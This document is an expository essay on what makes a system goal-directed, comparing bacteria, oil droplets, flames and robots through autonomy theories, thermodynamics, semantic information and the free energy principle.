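Only the bacterium meets all three conditions. The tremor comes from the person's own body but doesn't serve any of their norms. The warmth is good for the kitten, but its mother provides it.

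Barandiaran and colleagues trace all three conditions to what they call autonomous organisation, a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. In a cell, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to react, so the network produces its own boundary. The network also gives rise to a norm, because some conditions would break it up whether or not anyone cared. An agent is an autonomous system that adjusts its interactions with its surroundings in ways that help to keep it going. A bacterium does this when it swims to food, because the food sustains the network that powers its swimming.

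This answers a question Bedau left open, about which things can be better or worse off. It also distinguishes the bacterium from the missile. A missile can be stored for years, switched off, and remain a missile. Steering toward heat does nothing to preserve it, and a successful flight destroys it. Barandiaran and colleagues say that systems that satisfy only externally imposed norms shouldn't serve as models of agency.

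Tomczyk (2025) points out in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that none of the conditions mentions life. Barandiaran and colleagues regard life as sufficient for agency but not necessary. They think networks of habits or social processes might also qualify. A flame also keeps itself going, so the account needs the requirement of active regulation to exclude it. In a later essay, *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces agency from the first self-maintaining protocells (simple precursors of cells) to human beings.

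The account has more trouble with goals that don't help the individual. A Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns and dies. Its journey is one of the clearest cases of goal-directed behaviour in biology, but it destroys the system that was supposed to supply the norm. The behaviour is easy to explain by selected function, because salmon that spawned left descendants. One could treat the lineage as the self-maintaining system, but a lineage has no membrane, and it persists through reproduction and selection, which the account was meant to do without.

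Desmond also objects that self-maintenance consists of many capacities, and that natural selection may have shaped every one of them. A cell would then have only the autonomy of a sophisticated automaton. But this again assumes that a norm can't belong to a system if something else explains how the system came to have it.

### The gliding bird

Interactional asymmetry is hard to measure. We could check where the energy for an action comes from. That works for a cell pumping ions out through its membrane, but it fails for a gliding bird, as the 1943 classification did, because the wind supplies nearly all the energy.

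Alternatively, we could look for statistical influence by checking whether changes inside the system reliably come before changes in its surroundings. Here Barandiaran and colleagues compare someone falling off a cliff with someone diving from it. Gravity and air resistance dominate both descents, which differ physically only at the instant of take-off, so an observer would need many nearly identical falls and dives to detect the difference statistically.

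Their solution is to look for changes in the terms of the interaction. In symbols,

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where *p* is part of *Q*.

*S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of its surroundings, and *Q* is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical because the system and its surroundings influence each other. The third describes how the system changes some of those conditions, *p*, over a period *T*, and only *S* appears on its right-hand side. For the bird, *p* could be the angle of its wings. Bird and air push on each other throughout the glide, but the bird itself changes the angle. For the diver, the conditions change when the leg muscles push the body off solid ground into free fall.

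Barandiaran and colleagues admit that someone who models the glide could treat the angle of the wings as one more variable in *S*, which would remove the third equation and the asymmetry with it. They would like a principled way to decide whether the angle belongs in *S*, but don't have one. A missile that moves its fins fits the third equation as well as the bird does, so asymmetry doesn't help explain why the missile's goal isn't its own.

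*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026) reports that Simon McGregor objected in 2016 that the three conditions are hard to express mathematically, and recommended the intentional stance instead. Ohmura and colleagues reply that predicting behaviour isn't the same as finding its cause. But they also find it hard to locate the agent among the causes. A movement begins in the muscles, which respond to motor neurons, which respond to the motor cortex, and there is no obvious point at which the agent started it. They suggest that a higher level of organisation has its own laws and sets targets, which the level below reaches through feedback.

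### How a goal-directed act begins and ends

The 2009 definition also makes it hard to account for mistakes. On a literal reading, an adjustment is adaptive only if it helps to maintain the system, so a bacterium that swims toward something it can't digest wouldn't be acting at all. Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, try to explain error without appealing to evolutionary history. They treat a goal as a temporary attractor, a state toward which behaviour tends for a while. Not every state where a system ends up can count as a goal, because then death would be the ultimate goal of every animal and no system could fail.

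They describe a goal-directed act from start to finish.

1. Initiation. The goal begins to shape the behaviour. Someone who comes across a 50-euro note on a walk wasn't walking in order to find it, but does bend down in order to pick it up.
2. Execution. The agent can correct for disturbances, such as loose stones underfoot, and can change its method if something blocks the way.
3. Termination. The outcome makes a difference to what the agent does next. After a success, it moves on to another goal. After a failure, it may repeat the attempt, adjust it, try another method or give up and turn to something else.

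An agent doesn't have to do all of this every time, but it has to be disposed to. The last phase is the most original part, because older tests such as Nagel's stop at persistence and plasticity. A robot that halts when its task is complete may only have reached the end of its instructions. A faulty washing machine that runs the same programme repeatedly is persistent, but the results don't affect what it does.

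Goals also form a network. In the paper's example, a guest at a party wants ginger ale in a particular kind of glass. There is none in the fridge or the pantry, so the guest tries a shop and then a café. If every source failed, so would the larger goal of having that drink, and the guest would need another way to feel at ease. The goal at the top of the network is to maintain the person's whole organisation of habits and skills, which is again self-maintenance, but of a way of behaving instead of a body.

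Barandiaran and Rama apply the account to a mistake that infants make between about 8 and 12 months of age. An adult hides a toy at place A, and the infant finds it. After at least three rounds of this, the adult hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. A few seconds later, the infant searches at A. More rounds at A make the error more likely, and infants who are allowed to stand while searching do much better than those who sit. Barandiaran and Rama favour the explanation that the habit of reaching toward A competes with a recent memory of the toy at B. The error is then a failure of coordination between the infant's habits and present goal, so we can identify it without asking what infants' ancestors did.

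The infants seem to meet most of the requirements. In one experiment, they changed direction when the researchers moved the hiding place during the approach. In another, they looked at the adults more after searching in the wrong place, as if they had expected to find the toy. There is less evidence about what they do next, since experimenters usually start a new trial at that point. Barandiaran and Rama's claim that some infants go straight on to B is based on what psychologists told them.

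An engineer could build a delivery robot that did all these things. It could set off because of an order, steer around obstacles, try the back door when nobody answered the front, and give up and go on to the next address. Barandiaran and Rama would still deny that the goal was the robot's own, because a designer or user assigned it and the robot's existence as an agent doesn't depend on it. So the three phases improve the description of goal-directed behaviour, but we still need self-maintenance to decide whose goal it is.

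### Four test cases

History and self-maintenance usually go together, since nearly everything that maintains itself in the required way has evolved. To see which matters, we need cases where one is present without the other. The verdicts on the cases below follow from the definitions.

| Case | Does it have selected functions? | Does it maintain itself in the required way? |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of a bacterium that formed by chance | No | Yes |
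| A sterile animal | Yes | Yes |
| A virus outside a cell | Yes | No |
| A self-repairing robot | Only if design counts as selection | Perhaps, if it makes the parts it depends on |

If molecules drifting in a pond happened to form an exact copy of *E. coli*, the copy would swim up a sugar gradient, feed and divide like any other. But it would have no ancestors, so on the historical account its filaments wouldn't be for swimming, and they couldn't be faulty if they failed to turn. The filaments of its distant descendants would have a function, once selection had weeded out some poor swimmers, even though those descendants might behave exactly as the copy did. A defender of the account can say that such copies never occur and that biologists need a concept for real organisms. The account may be good enough for biology, but it is less convincing as an explanation of what makes a goal the system's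 own, because nothing about the copy's present condition distinguishes it from a bacterium with goals.

A mule keeps itself alive, and it inherited its heart and legs from ancestors that did reproduce, so both accounts allow it goals of its own, but they differ over particular goals. If a male mule tries to mate, the historical account says the behaviour has a function it can't fulfil. Mating does nothing to maintain the mule's body, so the other account would have to find the norm in the mule's organisation of habits.

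Unlike the chance copy, a virus has a history of selection, which shaped the proteins that attach it to a cell. Those proteins can also fail at their job. But outside a cell, the particle has no metabolism and makes none of its own parts. Inside, it depends on a network of processes that mostly belongs to the host. Anyone who thinks a selected function is enough for a goal should say that virus particles have goals. I find it more natural to say that their parts have functions but the particles have no goals, which suggests that history alone isn't enough.

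Whether the robot's goal is its own depends largely on what "self-repairing" means. A robot that swaps a worn wheel for a spare isn't autonomous in the 2009 sense, because its steel frame would last for years if it did nothing. A robot that gathered its own energy, made its own parts and would soon fall apart if it stopped working would come much closer to autonomy. Some people would still object that its engineers had given it the goal of staying intact. But anyone who thinks the chance copy has goals can't consistently make this objection, because they have already agreed that origins don't matter.

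### Farnsworth's levels of control

*How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* (Farnsworth, 2018) combines elements of both accounts and treats ownership as a matter of degree. An autonomous agent needs a goal stored inside it and organisational closure, which means that the interactions among its parts produce the form of the whole. A whirlpool has organisational closure but no stored goal. Farnsworth holds that so far only organisms have both, and that natural selection gave all of them the top-level goal of reproducing.

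He then counts the nested levels of goal-directed control within a system and calls the number its "will-nestedness", N. A star scores 0 because gravity and pressure hold it steady, but no stored value sets where they balance. A bacterium scores 1 because it regulates itself around stored values but inherited all of them. An organism that can learn a new set-point for itself scores at least 2.

Farnsworth also gives a 2 for selecting among competing actions, which fits less well. He sees an element of action selection in *Stentor*, a single-celled organism that attaches itself to a surface. After repeated irritation, it lets go and searches for a new place, ignoring things it would normally respond to. But *Stentor* could have inherited the switch between these two routines, just as *E. coli* inherited its swimming rule, and by that standard it should score 1.

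Farnsworth measures causal independence on a continuous scale using integrated information (φ), which neuroscientists developed for a theory of consciousness. It is roughly the information in a system as a whole beyond what its parts hold separately. For example, if two switches each copy the other's last position, and all starting positions are equally likely, the pair's present state completely determines its next state, which gives 2 bits of information. Knowing one switch's present state doesn't help predict that same switch's next state, so the parts separately provide 0 bits. On a simple version of the measure, φ is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If each switch instead stayed where it was, the whole would still provide 2 bits, but each part would provide 1, so φ would be 0.

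The main biological result Farnsworth cites comes from Antonopoulos and colleagues, who in 2016 simulated 277 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. They divided the network into six communities, with strong, fast connections within each and weaker, slower ones between them. In the simulation, φ was above zero across a wide range of settings and rose as the neurons became more synchronised.

The worm figure measures how integrated a model of the worm's neurons is, and it doesn't come from recordings of a living worm or cover the whole animal. It also doesn't show that the worm has a goal, since two switches that copy each other score above zero too. The relevant comparison would be between a bacterium and a missile's guidance system, but Farnsworth reports no such figures. He assigned the values of N by argument. His main proposition, which he offers for others to test, is that the highest level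 of goal-directed control in an organism is also the level at which its information is most integrated.

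## Do non-living systems ever behave as if they had goals?

A missile moves toward its target because engineers built it to. An oil droplet has no guidance system or moving parts, but in the right liquid it can travel through a maze to the exit, usually by the shortest route. Such cases make it harder to say what a bacterium has that simple physical systems lack, and several scientists have tried to explain the difference in purely physical terms.

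### Oil droplets in a maze

In *Maze Solving by Chemotactic Droplets*, Lagzi, Soh and colleagues (2010) put droplets into a maze with a source of acid at one exit. Adamatzky (2016) describes the set-up in *Physical maze solvers. All twelve prototypes implement 1961 Lee algorithm*. The silicone maze was about 16 millimetres across, and its 1.4-millimetre-wide channels were filled with an alkaline solution. A block of gel soaked in hydrochloric acid lay at that exit. Within about 40 seconds, the spreading acid had formed a gradient, with the liquid more acidic closer to the exit. The experimenters then added a one-microlitre droplet of mineral oil or another oily liquid, mixed with a fatty acid.

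The droplets travelled at about a millimetre per second, according to the chemistry blog post *The Chemotactic Droplet* (2010), and reached the exit in about a minute. Neatorama's *humans and rats can traverse a maze* (2010) mentions a droplet that went astray twice and corrected itself. This looks like persistence, one of Nagel's two signs of a goal-directed system.

The droplet moves because of surface tension, the pull that makes a liquid's surface act like a stretched skin. Fatty acid seeps out of the droplet, and its effect on surface tension depends on how acidic the water is, so the tension is different on the side facing the exit. Liquid at a surface flows from low tension to high tension, and this flow, called Marangoni flow, carries the droplet toward the acid.

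The acid, more than the droplet, solves the maze. Adamatzky compares it to an algorithm that C. Y. Lee published in 1961. The algorithm labels the exit 0, the squares next to it 1, the squares next to those 2, and so on. Always stepping to a lower number then gives a shortest path from any starting point. In the droplet's maze, acidity takes the place of the numbers. *Maze-solving by chemotaxis* (2010) reports that following a gradient works this way whatever the shape of the maze, and that it may also explain how certain parasitic worms take the shortest route through the pores in soil to a plant.

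Electricity can solve mazes too, though few people would say it has the goal of getting out. Adamatzky describes a maze etched in glass and filled with helium. A high voltage between the entrance and exit made the gas along the shortest path glow within half a second.

Hanczyc (2014), in *Droplets*, compares the maze-solving droplet to a ball rolling down a hill. The droplet moves only if there is a gradient, and stops once it reaches its lowest-energy state. But it is easier to redirect than a ball in a bowl. Hanczyc and colleagues made droplets of another oily liquid, decanol, that followed salt gradients, reversed direction repeatedly and went toward the stronger of two gradients. Moving a little salt is enough to give such a droplet a new destination. By Flint's standard of retargetability, this makes the droplet seem more like a robot, although the change is in the droplet's surroundings,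 whereas a robot's target is stored inside the robot.

The droplet would do badly in Hershberger's "looking glass world", where chicks had to run away from food to get it. If an experimenter moved the acid away whenever the droplet approached, the droplet would keep following the gradient, because failing could not change its response. So it isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' test.

### Droplets that make their own gradient

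Other droplets move even in a uniform liquid. Those in *Chemotaxis and auto-chemotaxis of self-propelling artificial droplet swimmers* (2016) swim by using up surfactant, a soap-like substance, from the water around them. In a maze with evenly spread surfactant, they wandered through all of it. When the exit was rich in surfactant, they moved toward it and tended to take the shortest path. This resembles how *E. coli* finds food.

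Some droplets don't need a chemical source at the exit. In *Automated decision-making by chemical echolocation in active droplets*, Mukhopadhyay, Niu and colleagues (2026) used droplets about 4 millimetres wide that slowly release a polymer (a long-chain molecule) into the water. The polymer lowers the surface tension nearby, and the resulting flow pushes the droplet away from areas where the polymer is concentrated. The polymer builds up in a dead end because it can't spread out, so a droplet at a junction tends to move into the open branch. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compare this to how a bat uses echoes.

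Sixty droplets, released one at a time in a maze with 17 junctions, took 321 seconds on average to get out. At each junction, about 80% took the correct path at the first attempt. If a droplet met every junction once and its turns were independent, it would have a 2% chance of taking no wrong turns. Most droplets therefore had to recover from at least one. When a dead end was twice as long as the correct path, at least 60% still took the correct path.

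In simulations, the droplets did best with an intermediate sensitivity to the polymer. Much less sensitive droplets moved almost at random, while much more sensitive ones reacted to slight gradients from all directions and made more mistakes. In a large simulated maze, droplets that made their own gradient got out in 78 minutes on average, while droplets attracted to a source at the exit took 191 minutes, because the source's signal was too weak near the entrance.

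These droplets move away from the polymer, which can look to an observer like wanting to leave the maze. They would also head for a large enclosed pool, because the polymer can spread out there without building up. A goal of finding the exit would not predict that. *Self-propulsion of chemically-active droplets* (2022) describes how active droplets in general move away from their own chemical trail.

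Living cells can solve mazes in nearly the same way. Adamatzky describes an experiment with epithelial cells, the kind that line the body's surfaces, in a maze filled evenly with a growth factor that attracts them. Dead ends contain only a limited amount of growth factor, whereas the exit connects to a large supply, so as a cell takes in the growth factor around it, it creates a gradient that leads it out. The cell removes an attractant while the droplet adds a repellent, but the maze guides both in the same way. Solving the maze therefore doesn't show an observer whether the cell has a goal that the droplet lacks.

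### Does a droplet ever move to keep itself going?

Hanczyc also describes droplets that carry their own fuel, a chemical that turns into surfactant when it meets alkaline water. The reaction is faster where the water is more alkaline and moves the droplet in that direction. The droplet can keep moving for minutes or hours, until its fuel runs out or its waste builds up. Because the reaction needs alkaline water, the droplet seems to be looking for what it needs to keep moving.

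Egbert (2021), in *Self-preserving mechanisms in motile oil droplets*, tested this idea in a computer model. In the first experiment, the droplet had a fixed supply of fuel. It moved toward more alkaline water, where it used up its fuel faster than a droplet that Egbert held in place, so its movement made the reaction end sooner. Both droplets made the same total amount of surfactant.

Egbert then let the droplet absorb more fuel from the water, with the fuel most concentrated in one place and the alkalinity highest in another. The droplet moved back and forth before settling between the two places. When Egbert made the fuel harder to absorb, the droplet settled closer to the fuel. When fuel was very easy to absorb, it settled at the most alkaline point. So the droplet's movements depended on what the reaction was short of, as well as on what was in the water.

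Some bacterial responses don't do this. Adler's mutant *E. coli* were strongly drawn to galactose even though they couldn't use it, so that response didn't depend on what the cell needed. Egbert notes that other responses in *E. coli* do depend on how well the cell's metabolism is working. But Egbert's refuelling droplet exists only in simulation, and when the simulated water could run out of fuel, the droplet eventually got stuck in an area it had already depleted.

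Egbert also stresses that the droplet itself isn't preserving anything. Oil in water stays together without a supply of energy, but the combination of the reaction, the surface flow and the movement, which support one another, needs one. Other droplets may even dissolve as a result of moving, as the title of *Phase-separated droplets swim to their dissolution* suggests. The protein droplets in that study moved along chemical gradients even without the enzyme that had made them active.

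### A candle flame

Unlike an oil droplet, a flame would stop existing without a supply of energy. Lundh (2025), in *The Whole Person. Towards a Naturalism of Minds and Persons*, summarises the philosopher Mark Bickhard's account of how a candle flame maintains itself. Its heat vaporises wax for fuel and keeps the temperature high enough for burning to continue. The hot gas rises, carrying away waste and drawing in fresh oxygen. If a draught bends the flame without putting it out, the flame returns to its former shape. Heylighen defines a goal as a state that a system returns to and needs energy to maintain, so a flame has a goal by this definition.

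Bickhard distinguishes a candle from a bacterium by what each can do when conditions change. A candle running out of wax has no other process to switch to, while a bacterium can switch between swimming and tumbling, depending on which is more likely to keep it alive. Bickhard calls this recursive self-maintenance, because the bacterium maintains its ability to maintain itself.

*Defining Lyfe in the Universe* reaches a similar conclusion. Fire uses up energy, amplifies itself and keeps its temperature within certain limits, but it can't fully regulate its behaviour or learn. *On the definition of a self-sustaining chemical reaction system* disputes another common argument, that fire merely uses up energy while life uses it to create order. Living things also use up energy and increase disorder if we count their surroundings, and fire can produce order, as in a whirling column of flame.

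Some non-living structures do more than a flame to sustain themselves. Egbert describes an experiment in which a high voltage made metal balls, partly submerged in oil, line up into branching trees. A tree falls apart without the voltage, and it shifts to positions where the voltage across it is higher. But the balls have no separate mechanism, like a bacterium's receptors, to detect the voltage and select a response.

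In *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, Deacon and García-Valdecasas note that processes like a candle flame tend to bring themselves to an end. They argue that two such processes can be linked so that each creates conditions that support the other and stop it from running to completion. The flame isn't linked to a process that restrains it, so it burns until the wax is gone.

### Why self-propulsion isn't enough

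Physicists use the term "active matter" for large collections of units that each use energy to move or exert force. It includes flocks of birds and swimming bacteria, but also microscopic beads that propel themselves by speeding up a chemical reaction on one side of their surface. Layers of rods on a vibrating plate are included too, although they would probably not count as active in the 1943 classification, because the plate supplies their energy directly.

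Moving under one's own power doesn't require a destination. Take a bead that swims across a flat surface at speed *v*, and let τ be roughly the time it takes for random jostling to change its direction. Over a long time *t*, its typical distance from where it started is

√(2*v*²τ*t*).

At 10 micrometres per second, with τ equal to 5 seconds, the bead swims 10 millimetres in 1,000 seconds but typically ends up only 1 millimetre from where it started, in no particular direction. Its movements carry no information about where anything else is, so in the terms of "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) they are active but not purposeful.

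Groups of such beads can still look purposeful. If crowding slows the beads down, they spend longer in crowded places, which makes those places more crowded and slows them further. Beads that move at random can therefore form dense clusters without attracting one another, though someone watching might think they were seeking company.

### The principle of least action

Even the motion of a thrown ball can look goal-directed because of how physicists can calculate it. Suppose a ball leaves the ground and lands two seconds later. For any path it might take in that time, the action is

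S = ∫ (kinetic energy − potential energy) d*t*.

The ball's real path has a smaller action than any path close to it. If gravity accelerates the ball at 10 metres per second squared, simple arcs of different heights have the following actions per kilogram.

| Greatest height of the arc | Action (joule-seconds per kilogram) |
|---|---|
| 0 metres (the ball stays on the ground) | 0 |
| 3 metres | −28 |
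| 5 metres | −33.3 |
| 7 metres | −28 |
| 10 metres | 0 |

The ball rises 5 metres, as if it had compared all the arcs in advance and picked the best one for landing on time. Light also seems to compare paths in advance, since it usually takes the quickest route between two points.

But the landing place and time are inputs to the calculation. The physicist chose them, and the principle then fills in the path between. Newton's laws give the same path without mentioning where the ball lands, because the ball's position and speed at each moment determine what it does next. If someone hits the ball in mid-air, it doesn't return to its old course so as to land on time. It follows a new path, which has the least action for a different landing. The ball therefore lacks persistence, even though one can describe every path it takes as the solution to a minimisation problem. (In some cases the real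 path doesn't minimise the action at all. A small change to the path just makes almost no difference to it.)

Being able to describe a system mathematically as maximising or minimising something isn't evidence that the system has a goal. This matters for proposals that use mathematics from physics to define agents.

### Kauffman's work cycle

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman asked what a physical system must be to act on its own behalf. In a statement on the website Edge, he observed that physics contains only "happenings", whereas a bacterium swimming toward glucose seems to be doing something. He answered that an autonomous agent must be able to reproduce and perform a thermodynamic work cycle, though he said he wasn't sure.

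In a work cycle, a system uses energy to do work and then returns to its starting state so it can repeat the process, as a piston does in an engine. In Edge's *THE ADJACENT POSSIBLE*, Kauffman gives the example of a bacterium spinning its flagellum, the filament that drives it through the water. He thinks nearly all free-living cells can both perform work cycles and reproduce. A steam engine performs work cycles but can't reproduce.

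The maze-solving droplet fails both conditions because it moves down its gradient once and stops, and it leaves no copies of itself. Some droplets divide, but division alone isn't reproduction in the usual sense. Hanczyc describes droplets that split repeatedly until they were too small to see, because they couldn't grow between divisions. The droplets in *Acceleration of lipid reproduction by emergence of microscopic motion* come closer. They moved toward a reservoir of the raw material for the lipid that fuelled them, and, as the title indicates, this movement sped up the lipid's reproduction.

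A flame is harder to classify than the droplet. One candle can light another, so flames arguably reproduce. A steady flame fails the work-cycle condition because it pushes hot air upward continuously, without repeatedly returning to a starting state. But this seems a rather technical reason to deny that a flame acts on its own behalf.

Kauffman's definition also doesn't require goal-directed behavior. Adler's mutants that didn't respond to any attractant still spun their flagella and divided, so they qualify as agents, even though their swimming wasn't directed at anything. Conversely, a mule can look for food but doesn't qualify, because it normally can't reproduce.

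### Information that a system needs to persist

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define semantic information as the information a system has about its surroundings that helps it stay in existence. They measure it by scrambling the correlations between the system and its surroundings and checking whether the system lasts as well as before.

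They apply the idea to three examples.

- If someone swaps rocks between fields, the rocks are no more likely to have crumbled into dust after a year.
- If someone moves hurricanes to other places with a warm ocean and cold air, they are about as strong an hour later as they would have been.
- If someone moves birds that have stored food to other forests, the birds can't find their stores, and more of them die within the year.

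The bird's information about its forest is therefore valuable in a way that the rock's and the hurricane's information is not. Information can also have negative value. A mutant bacterium that detected food and swam away from it would do better with no information.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure how well a system persists by the entropy of its state, which is low if the system reliably stays within a small set of states. Suppose a mouse will starve unless it finds cheese, which is equally likely to be on its left or right. For simplicity, assume there is one state in which the mouse is alive and eight equally likely ones in which it is dead. A mouse that knows where the cheese is always survives, so the entropy is 0. If we scramble its information, it survives half the time, and the entropy rises to 2.5 bits. One bit of information about the cheese therefore lowers the entropy by 2.5 bits.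 If the mouse also has 1,000 bits of information about things that don't affect its survival, only one of its 1,001 bits is semantic.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information. A bacterium that swims toward food has some, because it would be less likely to survive without information about where the food is. A flame probably has very little because, like the hurricanes, flames moved between similar candles would do about equally well. A thermostat's information about the room isn't semantic either, because it does nothing to preserve the thermostat.

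How much information seems to be worth to the oil droplet depends on what we include in its state. If we include only whether the droplet is intact, it needs no information, because oil in water stays together wherever it goes. But suppose we also include its position, and the acid is equally likely to be at either of two exits. Droplets that follow the acid end up at one exit or the other, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. If scrambling the information left them spread evenly over 64 places in the maze, the entropy would be 6 bits. The information would then seem to be worth 5 bits, even though the droplets would stay intact without it.

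Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the measure of persistence, the boundary of the system and the time period. Over one second, even the bird's memory of its food stores would have no value. They suggest choosing the boundary and period that give the most semantic information, which might let researchers find agents automatically. They also point out that low entropy doesn't guarantee that a system remains the same kind of thing, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy.

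### Giving molecules a utility function

*A unified theory of emergent equilibrium phenomena in active and passive matter* (Venkatasubramanian, Sivaram and Das, 2022) uses a scale of agency that runs from 0% for gas molecules, which have no goals, to 100% for perfectly rational economic agents. Bacteria, ants and most people are in between. The theory describes all of them by giving each unit a utility and finding the arrangement in which no unit could increase its utility by moving.

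For a gas molecule in state *i*, the utility is

h_i = −βE_i − ln N_i,

where E_i is the energy of the state, N_i is the number of molecules in it, and β is larger at lower temperatures. For a bacterium in region *i*, it is

h_i = αc_i − ln N_i,

where c_i is the concentration of food and α is how strongly the food attracts the bacterium. In both equations, the last term makes crowded places less attractive.

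If one of two regions has more food, so that αc is higher there by 1, the utilities are equal when that region holds *e* (about 2.7) times as many bacteria as the other. If βE is lower by 1 in one of two gas states, that state also holds about 2.7 times as many molecules as the other. The theory predicts the same split in both cases, though Venkatasubramanian and colleagues say that many biological agents have a purpose, unlike the molecules.

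This is useful for predicting how large groups will spread out, and it helps explain why some active matter looks like ordinary matter in equilibrium. But it can't show which groups have goals, because an observer has to decide that before placing them on the scale. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues accept that self-propelled particles don't really pursue goals, but say they can be treated as if they did. The bacterium therefore counts as partly purposeful, and the droplet presumably only seems to be. The paper doesn't place a flame on the scale, and its equations describe large populations rather than a single flame.

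### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle is an ambitious attempt to describe persistence and goal-directed behaviour with the same mathematics. Its "free energy" is a statistical quantity, not physical energy. The argument has four steps.

1. Divide the world into a system's internal states, the external states around it, and a boundary between them, called a Markov blanket. The boundary consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. Once we know the state of the boundary, the inside tells us nothing more about the outside.
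2. If the system persists, it spends most of its time in a limited range of states. Other states are rare, and therefore "surprising". The surprise of a sensory state *s* is −ln p(*s*).
3. Because the inside and the outside influence each other through the boundary, we can often treat the internal states as if they stood for beliefs about the outside. The free energy is the surprise plus a number that measures how far these beliefs are from the best ones given *s*.
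4. We can then describe the system as reducing its free energy. Changes to internal states improve the beliefs, which looks like perception. Changes to active states lead to less surprising sensory states, which looks like action. Friston calls the whole process active inference.

Suppose a lizard is warm 90% of the time and now feels cold. The surprise is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. Given the cold, there is an 80% chance that the lizard is in the shade and a 20% chance that the sun has gone behind a cloud, but its internal states represent these as equally likely. This mismatch adds 0.22, for a free energy of 2.53. If the internal states change to match the actual probabilities, the free energy falls to 2.30. To lower it further, the lizard has to move. Once it is warm again and its internal states match its new surroundings, the free energy is −ln 0.9, or 0.11.

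Here, "surprising" means only that a state is rare for that system. Warmth is surprising for a salmon that lives in cold water. The least surprising thing for a stone is usually to stay where it is, which takes no effort. Like the principle of least action, the principle can therefore describe a great many systems that nobody thinks have goals.

Friston and colleagues accept that the principle is very general, and they distinguish several kinds of "particle", their word for anything with a Markov blanket. *Path Integrals, Particular Kinds, and Strange Things* (2023) separates inert particles, which have no active states, from active ones. Some active particles are "strange", meaning that their active states influence their internal states only through their senses, so we can describe them as inferring their own actions. Friston and colleagues suggest that strange particles are the best candidates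 for describing systems that seem to act on their own account.

*The Markov Blankets of Life* (Kirchhoff et al., 2018) makes a different distinction, between "mere" and "adaptive" active inference. Its example of mere active inference is a pair of pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam. Each clock slightly shakes the beam, which affects the other, until the two synchronize. The state of one clock then carries information about the state of the other, so in a formal sense each infers what the other is doing. Adaptive active inference requires a model that extends into the future, so that the system can compare the likely results of different actions and change how it interacts with its surroundings, whereas a pendulum can only respond to the present push.

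Critics object that a principle that covers pendulums can't explain what is special about agents. Bruineberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, add that a Markov blanket began as a tool for simplifying statistical models, and that finding one in a model doesn't by itself show that the system has a real boundary. Defenders reply that the principle provides a common language and was never meant to separate agents from everything else. To do that, they use distinctions such as the one between "mere" and "adaptive" active inference.

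The reply is reasonable, but it depends on those distinctions. The general principle applies to the bacterium, and also to the oil droplet if we can draw a stable boundary around it. Whether it applies to the flame is disputed. Friston argued in 2013 that a candle flame can't have a Markov blanket because gas flows through its surface too quickly for any pattern of molecules to last, though the flame might still have one in a model based on temperature instead of molecules.

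The adaptive version excludes the flame and the droplet, since neither compares possible futures. The bacterium is a less clear case. When *E. coli* swims up a gradient, it responds to its recent past. Its response to warming looks more like prediction, but the cell may have inherited a fixed link between warmth and a coming loss of oxygen, without being able to compare the outcomes of preparing and not preparing.

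## Is goal-directedness a fact about the system or about the observer's description?

The free energy principle allows a physicist to describe two pendulum clocks as inferring each other's movements, but hardly anyone thinks clocks really make inferences. Biologists use similar language about bacteria, hares and honeybees, and disagree about whether it is literally true. Realists think organisms really pursue goals. Their opponents think "goal" is at best shorthand for what mechanisms do. Other researchers mostly ask whether talk of goals leads to good predictions and experiments.

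### Are organisms causes of what they do?

The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, a realist, told Quanta Magazine that agency is an entity's capacity to act for reasons of its own. He thinks all living organisms can be genuine causes. In the magazine's example, when you make coffee, we would say that you made it, not your atoms or your genes. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, object that biologists usually attribute all the causal power to an organism's parts and none to the organism as a whole.

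One can argue for this view by asking which changes would have altered the outcome. Suppose someone makes coffee to stay awake. If one of their neurons had fired slightly later, they would still have made it. If the kettle had been broken, they would have boiled the water in a pan. But if they had decided to go back to bed, they wouldn't have made any. The person's goal therefore seems a better candidate for the cause than any single neuron. The goal can consist entirely of brain activity, so the argument doesn't require an extra force.

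The Quanta essay gives the example of a hare running from a fox. Genes may make hares cautious, but they don't determine whether this hare will dart left or right. The hare also had no goal of escaping this fox until the fox appeared. A critic can reply that the hare may have inherited a general rule for dealing with predators, which the fox merely triggered.

The essay also points to "behavioral drive", in which a change in behaviour alters evolution. If some animals start eating a new plant, natural selection may then favour those that digest it best. This shows that behaviour can influence evolution, but not that the behaviour has to be goal-directed, since seeds that the wind carries to an island also face new selection pressures.

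### The case that agency adds nothing

In *Biological agency*, a critique in the Journal of Evolutionary Biology, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) find no evidence that treating organisms as agents could advance experimental research. They think natural selection explains why organisms behave as if they had goals, and mechanisms explain how. They attribute goals in any further sense only to humans and perhaps a few other animals with complex nervous systems.

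One of their examples is a healing wound. Saying that it heals because the organism has the goal of healing doesn't help predict when healing will go wrong, as when a tumour forms. Biologists make progress by studying the signals that control clotting, inflammation and the growth of new cells. Similarly, *E. coli* can switch from digesting glucose to lactose. One can call this a choice, but some purely chemical reactions also switch between stable patterns.

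They also argue that nobody can test whether an organism as a whole causes something. Destroying, moving or squeezing a yeast cell affects nearly everything the cell does. Any more precise experiment changes a part or property of the cell, so it provides evidence about that part or property.

The argument about wounds is stronger than the one about whole organisms. Changing someone's mind about coffee also means changing something in their brain, but that doesn't show that their decision made no difference. If changing one part of an animal redirected all its behaviour toward a new end, that would be evidence that the part helps set a goal.

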